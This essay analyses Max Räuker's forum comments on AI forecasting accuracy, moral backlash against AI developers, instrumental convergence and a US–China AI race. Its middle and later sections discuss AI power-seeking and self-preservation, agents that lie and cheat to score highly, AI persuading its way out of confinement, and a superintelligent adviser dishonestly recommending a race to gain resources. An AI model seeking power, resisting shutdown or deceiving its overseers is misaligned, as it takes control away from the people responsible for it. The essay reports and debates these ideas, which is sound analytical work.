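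The panel's earlier forecasts about mathematics were less accurate. In 2025 only 23% of the experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2030. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had scored 94% by September 2026. The median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. According to Alexander, top forecasters had put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 5% a few months earlier.

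Räuker's old tournament shows the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be scored by September 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

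By contrast, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 look fairly good in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Forecasters expected a FrontierMath score of 40% and the result was 40.7%, though they were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. People may well be able to forecast AI a year ahead and still go wrong over five years. The misses also aren't independent, so counting them exaggerates how badly forecasters did. Anyone who underestimates the general pace of AI will be too low on nearly every benchmark at once, although that is also the mistake that matters most for a timeline.

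Räuker gave no evidence for his doubt in November 2025, but it has held up well. Readers could correct for a consistent error by moving the experts' dates forward, but they would have to guess how far, and forecasters adjust too. Todd, who is on the panel, had corrected two causes of his own underestimates by the end of 2025, so anyone still adding a correction to his forecasts after that might have overshot.

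The scores don't show whom to trust on the larger questions either. In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. This makes it more important to look at their reasons, as Räuker recommended, but an expert who was wrong about the pace of AI may have been wrong about the cruxes too. If the experts had not given numbers, no one could have shown that they underestimated that pace, which is a good argument for Murphy's side.

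## His replies to arguments about public opinion, power-seeking and an AI race

In a LessWrong discussion of what AI might be able to do by 2040, Räuker, writing as MaxRa, asked whether anyone had predictions about international conflict over AI and the level of "freaking out about AI". He later shared some of his own opinions on both subjects in EA Forum comments.

### Shaming AI researchers

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, wrote *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) for an essay contest on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2043. He thought most forecasters focused on the technical difficulty and assumed that money and talent would keep flowing in. He expected public anger to cut them off. People had grown up with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, so he thought a few vivid harms could turn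 an old fear into hatred. He considered the most likely triggers to be mass unemployment among white-collar professionals, sexual uses such as deepfake pornography, and violence such as hacked cars and assassination drones.

In Miller's account, the anger would then spread to everyone the industry depends on. Researchers would leave for jobs that did not disgust their neighbours, and investors would avoid AI as many avoid tobacco. Banks, lawyers and landlords would refuse to deal with AI companies for fear of guilt by association. Governments could easily ban something that voters already considered evil, as they did with chemical weapons. Miller meant a stigma so strong that parents would disown children who worked on AI, and people would divorce spouses who did.

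Max Räuker quoted that last prediction, probably in June 2023, and called such a backlash "extremely unlikely to happen, even if we put all our resources on it". He thought AI was too broad a category, so people would blame killer robots on the firms that built them. He expected many other developers to seem reasonable and publicly condemn the worst uses. He also thought useful applications would clearly outweigh the harms, which he remembered as small in scale.

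Miller also offered a precedent in the comments, claiming that the political left had held back behaviour genetics and intelligence research by denying them students, grants and journals. Räuker answered that these subjects were easy targets because they were niche and had little money or cultural support, and that even they had suffered nothing close to the stigma Miller foresaw for AI. Nobody in the thread seems to have replied.

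Räuker is convincing about the prediction he quoted. Another reader suggested nuclear power as a technology that public hostility slowed, and noted that few people look down on nuclear scientists. But this example also shows the limits of Räuker's reply, because a backlash can slow a technology without people looking down on its engineers or divorcing them. Miller's conclusion required only enough support for a backlash from the public, the media, politicians or investors to handicap the industry, and Räuker did not argue against that.

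His third reason has a further problem. The harms Miller described included millions of lost jobs in law, accounting, medicine and software, which is a large harm and one that grows with the benefits. An AI that does an accountant's work well helps the clients and threatens the accountant. Some people also object to the developers' aim, whatever their products do, and a company can't distance itself from its own aim as it could from someone else's killer robot. One commenter reported that when people who worked far from AI heard OpenAI's mission, which was to build systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, they immediately called it dystopian.

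The breadth of the term "AI" has been a difficulty for campaigners, though. In a later discussion of the strategy, one participant wanted terms that would separate developers of safe, narrow tools from those "trying to build a Sand God", because only the second group needed stigmatising. Another preferred boycotts to ostracism, because AI developers mostly mix with other developers and like-minded enthusiasts, who won't shun them.

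Miller took no position in the 2023 essay on whether a backlash would be good, but he has since become a campaigner himself. In 2025 he told a National Conservatism conference that AI developers were "betrayers of our species", and he made his case online in *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human). A reader objected that Miller said he didn't want AI to become a partisan issue but then described it as a liberal project, which might lead liberals to support AI. AI researchers despised by only one political camp would still have friends, landlords and investors in the other.

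Later events fit parts of both views. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the US midterm elections had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, and that AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control. The center has itself supported licences for the most capable models, and candidates win for many reasons, but these events look like the political pressure Miller predicted. Still, someone can vote for regulation and be happy to rent to an AI researcher. The newsletter also reported that critics were accusing Anthropic, one of the leading developers, of recklessness as it went public, so the criticism had not cut it off from investors.

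Miller's forecast could still come true, because he expected unemployment to provoke a backlash between about 2028 and 2043. But AI has advanced so fast that such a backlash might come too late to slow it. A commenter feared in 2023 that there would be too little time between people realising that AI would take their jobs and AI being able to do so. Once AI could do the jobs, a strike would achieve nothing, because nobody would need the strikers.

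### Warnings that come too early

Some people had the opposite worry, that the public would lose interest. If researchers warn of catastrophe and AI then improves slowly for decades, people may decide the warnings were false alarms and ignore the researchers when the danger is real. Räuker addressed this in two comments, which appear on his profile without the text he was answering. Their place in the list suggests he wrote them around June 2023.

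Räuker wrote that he would be "very surprised" if people came to see AI as mostly free of risk. He expected that as more people used AI, it would more often play a part in something harmful, and he mentioned a chatbot that had apparently facilitated a suicide. He also cited the rapper Snoop Dogg, who had said that talking to an AI felt like being in a film and that he had heard one of its creators call it unsafe. Räuker thought this reaction was fairly typical and would grow stronger even if progress was slow and mostly benign. He expected that more serious people would then start thinking about the risks, making the concern more credible.

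He also considered two harder cases. If AI research more or less stopped, which he thought unlikely, he expected companies to still build assistants, companions and automation on the existing models. These would change people's lives too much for anyone to call AI a "nothingburger", a word he had heard people use for nanotechnology. If applications stagnated too, he would expect the cause to be something external, such as a financial crisis, which people wouldn't hold against those who had given the warnings.

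This last step is the weakest, because applications can also stagnate when the technology disappoints. This happened to AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when funders withdrew after systems fell short of what had been promised. People can also worry about AI without believing the original warnings. Many people think social media harms teenagers, but hardly any of them expect it to end civilisation. After thirty years of mildly harmful AI, the public could be very worried about chatbots and still conclude that the extinction warnings were a false alarm. Räuker gave good reasons to think that AI would not seem harmless, but that alone would not keep the warnings credible.

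His LessWrong example of bias in machine learning offers some support, since that concern spread while AI was still fairly weak. But the person who replied to him there attributed its success partly to the left-leaning politics of universities and technology companies, and fear of extinction has no obvious similar political base. It might gain one if AI became a partisan issue, but that would put off the other side.

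Nobody has been able to observe the world of slow AI progress that Räuker described. The lawsuits and election results of 2026 fit his expectation that wider use brings more visible trouble, but AI also became far more capable in those years, so there is no way to tell how much concern wider use alone would have caused. A slowdown remained possible for some time. In September 2025, even Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose median date for AGI was 2029, gave a 10–20% chance of a long plateau in AI progress, according to Rodriguez in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*.

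### Wealth and omnipotence

On 27 June 2023 the Center for AI Safety posted a newsletter issue on the Forum that questioned instrumental convergence, a common reason for expecting AI to be dangerous. This is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reasons to want the same means. An AI trying to cure a disease and one trying to prove theorems could both do more with extra computers and money, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. Carlsmith (2021) used similar reasoning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to argue that AI agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans.

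The philosopher Nick Bostrom's statement of the thesis claims that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. The second claim doesn't follow automatically from the first, because a useful means can have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits.

In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety objected that seeking power takes time and effort that an agent could spend on its actual goal, that the attempt may fail, and that developers might give an AI an aversion to power. It also described a new paper, apparently Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, which uses decision theory to examine agents whose basic desires are random. According to the Center's summary, there is no reason to expect such agents to seek power or preserve themselves. The Center added, as an analogy,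 that people could reach some of their goals more easily if they were immortal or omnipotent, but few spend their lives trying to become so.

Räuker thought the "fairer" comparison was with wealth, which is arguably as close to omnipotence as a human can get and a lot of people do pursue. He added that a shortage of money is a bigger obstacle than a short life for nearly everyone. The exceptions might be the richest 10,000 or so people, and he guessed that at least 5% of them invest heavily in their own longevity.

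He was right to change the comparison. People don't pursue omnipotence, because they can't get it, so their lack of interest is weak evidence about how agents that could gain a great deal of power would behave. People who want to raise children, collect paintings or fund a charity all seek wealth, as the thesis predicts. His longevity figure supports him less. It is a guess, and at the low end it would mean that 95% of the people who could most easily afford to pursue a longer life don't make much effort to.

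Wealth also illustrates how people usually stop pursuing resources when getting more would make their goals harder to achieve. Suppose a novelist has a 20% chance of finishing a good book. Two years in a well-paid job would buy her time to write and raise that chance to 30%, so she takes the job. Trying to become a billionaire would take twenty years, would probably fail, and would cut her chance to 5%, so she doesn't try. But if she could earn a billion in an afternoon, she would do that first and then return to the book.

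How far the analogy carries over to AI therefore depends on how difficult and risky it would be for an AI to gain power. People have one body and a limited working life, and others resist them if they grab too much. Software that can copy itself and work around the clock may be able to acquire many more resources easily, though resistance from other AI systems might make this harder. People also tend to stop wanting more at some point, whereas *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical superintelligence with a vast number of strange preferences, some of which could never be fully satisfied. Even one of those would give it a use for every extra resource. Human behaviour can't confirm this assumption about what such a system would want.

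The comparison also calls for caution because people may want money for status or out of habit, and an AI need not share those motives. Most people also get money by working or trading within the law, which is far from Carlsmith's concern about power over humans. In an older LessWrong comment, Räuker suggested that people generally care more about the suffering of others as they grow richer, because basic needs no longer compete with higher ones. Someone replied that empathy might not grow as fast as the capacity to do harm, and pointed out that there are about seven farmed birds and mammals for every human. The reply matters more for AI, because a system could do enormous damage while pursuing its own goals without wishing anyone ill.

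The newsletter's caveats are probably more relevant to AI than either analogy. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, and researchers had found that agents trained to score highly in text-based games often lie, cheat and steal. Agents that spread successfully will also have more influence in the future than those that don't. Similarly, the few people who pursue wealth hardest can end up with a large share of it, even if everyone else stops early.

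Another item in the same newsletter linked to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which reported on a paper that OpenAI sent to officials at the European Commission and the Council in September 2022. In a comment on that item, Räuker relayed a denial from the two lawmakers who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, who said that OpenAI never sent them the paper and did not contact them until 2023. Their denial usefully corrects the idea that OpenAI had won over Parliament, but it does not concern the Commission and Council officials to whom OpenAI sent the paper.

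### Advice from a superintelligence

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before founding the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that produces a podcast, he risked millions of dollars in equity by refusing to promise not to criticise OpenAI. The 80,000 Hours interview with him appeared on the Forum on 21 October 2025.

In the interview he argued that competition between the United States and China would override caution. The first country whose superintelligences built and ran a robot economy would gain huge economic and military advantages, and might even be able to dismantle its rival's nuclear deterrent. Strong norms discourage countries from using nuclear weapons, but he saw no such norm against using superintelligence on a rival. When Rodriguez asked how confident he was that leaders would see the matter as close to existential,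 he answered that it would be existential if one side raced and the other didn't. Leaders who hadn't already seen this would do so once they had superintelligences, which would recognise it and probably tell them.

Räuker thought this "should be thought through more deeply". He objected first that leaders such as Vladimir Putin (apparently since 2017) already believe in the abstract that AI is existentially important but don't act on it. Second, advisers in both countries very probably make the same case already, and it was unclear to him that Donald Trump, for example, would trust a superintelligence much more than he trusts them. Finally, he doubted that a superintelligence would recommend racing. He thought one built with current methods would probably urge cooperation, and at most some limited racing such as "defensive acceleration" (speeding up technologies that protect people). Kokotajlo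 does not seem to have replied.

The first objection shows that beliefs about the distant future seldom change policy. It is weaker evidence of what leaders would do if they had a working superintelligence and a rival was perhaps months from having one too. Räuker is right only if leaders would stay as passive then as they were when AI could do little. Kokotajlo has to assume that a demonstration would persuade them after years of speeches and briefings had failed, which seems more plausible than Räuker allows.

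Trust is a harder problem for Kokotajlo's argument, which requires the AI to be right about the strategy, report it honestly and be believed. An AI with a long record of good advice might earn more trust than any human adviser, and a superintelligence would presumably be very persuasive. Räuker and Kokotajlo had previously disagreed about AI persuasion on LessWrong. Räuker found it unrealistic that AI would manipulate its designers before other applications had transformed the world. Kokotajlo, though "very unconfident", thought that AI able to argue its way out of confinement would come soon after charismatic AI companions.

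But Kokotajlo also expected that superintelligent AI would, by default, pursue its own goals and take over. An AI adviser with its own goals might recommend a race whether or not racing served the country, because a race would give it factories and robots. This makes the outcome Kokotajlo feared more likely, but it also gives leaders a good reason to distrust the advice. Räuker's last objection assumes the opposite, that training leaves the AI cautious and that no government retrains it or replaces it with a more compliant model.

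Even an honest AI could give either answer, because the danger of being the only one to slow down doesn't settle what to do. Suppose each country values the outcomes as follows:

- both slow down: 10
- both race: 4
- it races while the other slows down: 8
- it slows down while the other races: 0

Let *p* be the chance that the other country slows down. Slowing down is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 4*p*. Slowing down is better if *p* is above two-thirds, so an honest adviser would recommend cooperation once it was fairly confident that the rival would cooperate too. If racing while the other country slowed down were worth 12, racing would be better at every value of *p*, and a promise from the rival would make no difference. An adviser might put that value below 10 if it thought that the winner of a hurried race would probably lose control of its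 AI.

Kokotajlo's proposals in the interview fit the first case. He said that leaders in a race would often want a deal very badly, but that neither side would trust the other not to run a secret data centre. He wanted more research on how to track AI chips and check what they are doing, so that each side could verify that the other was complying. In the example, verification raises *p*. A deal with penalties for cheating could also make racing alone less attractive. So he and Räuker both thought that the two governments might prefer to cooperate. In his last objection, Räuker adds an adviser who might tell them so, but he doesn't explain how they would come to trust each other.

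Kokotajlo has since put more of his effort into such a deal. In late July 2026 he spoke to Rodriguez again, about *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which his team sets out how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development. According to the summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he presents it as a proposal rather than a prediction, so he isn't retracting what he said about a race. In 2025 he had put the odds of a good future based on international coordination at about 25–30%.
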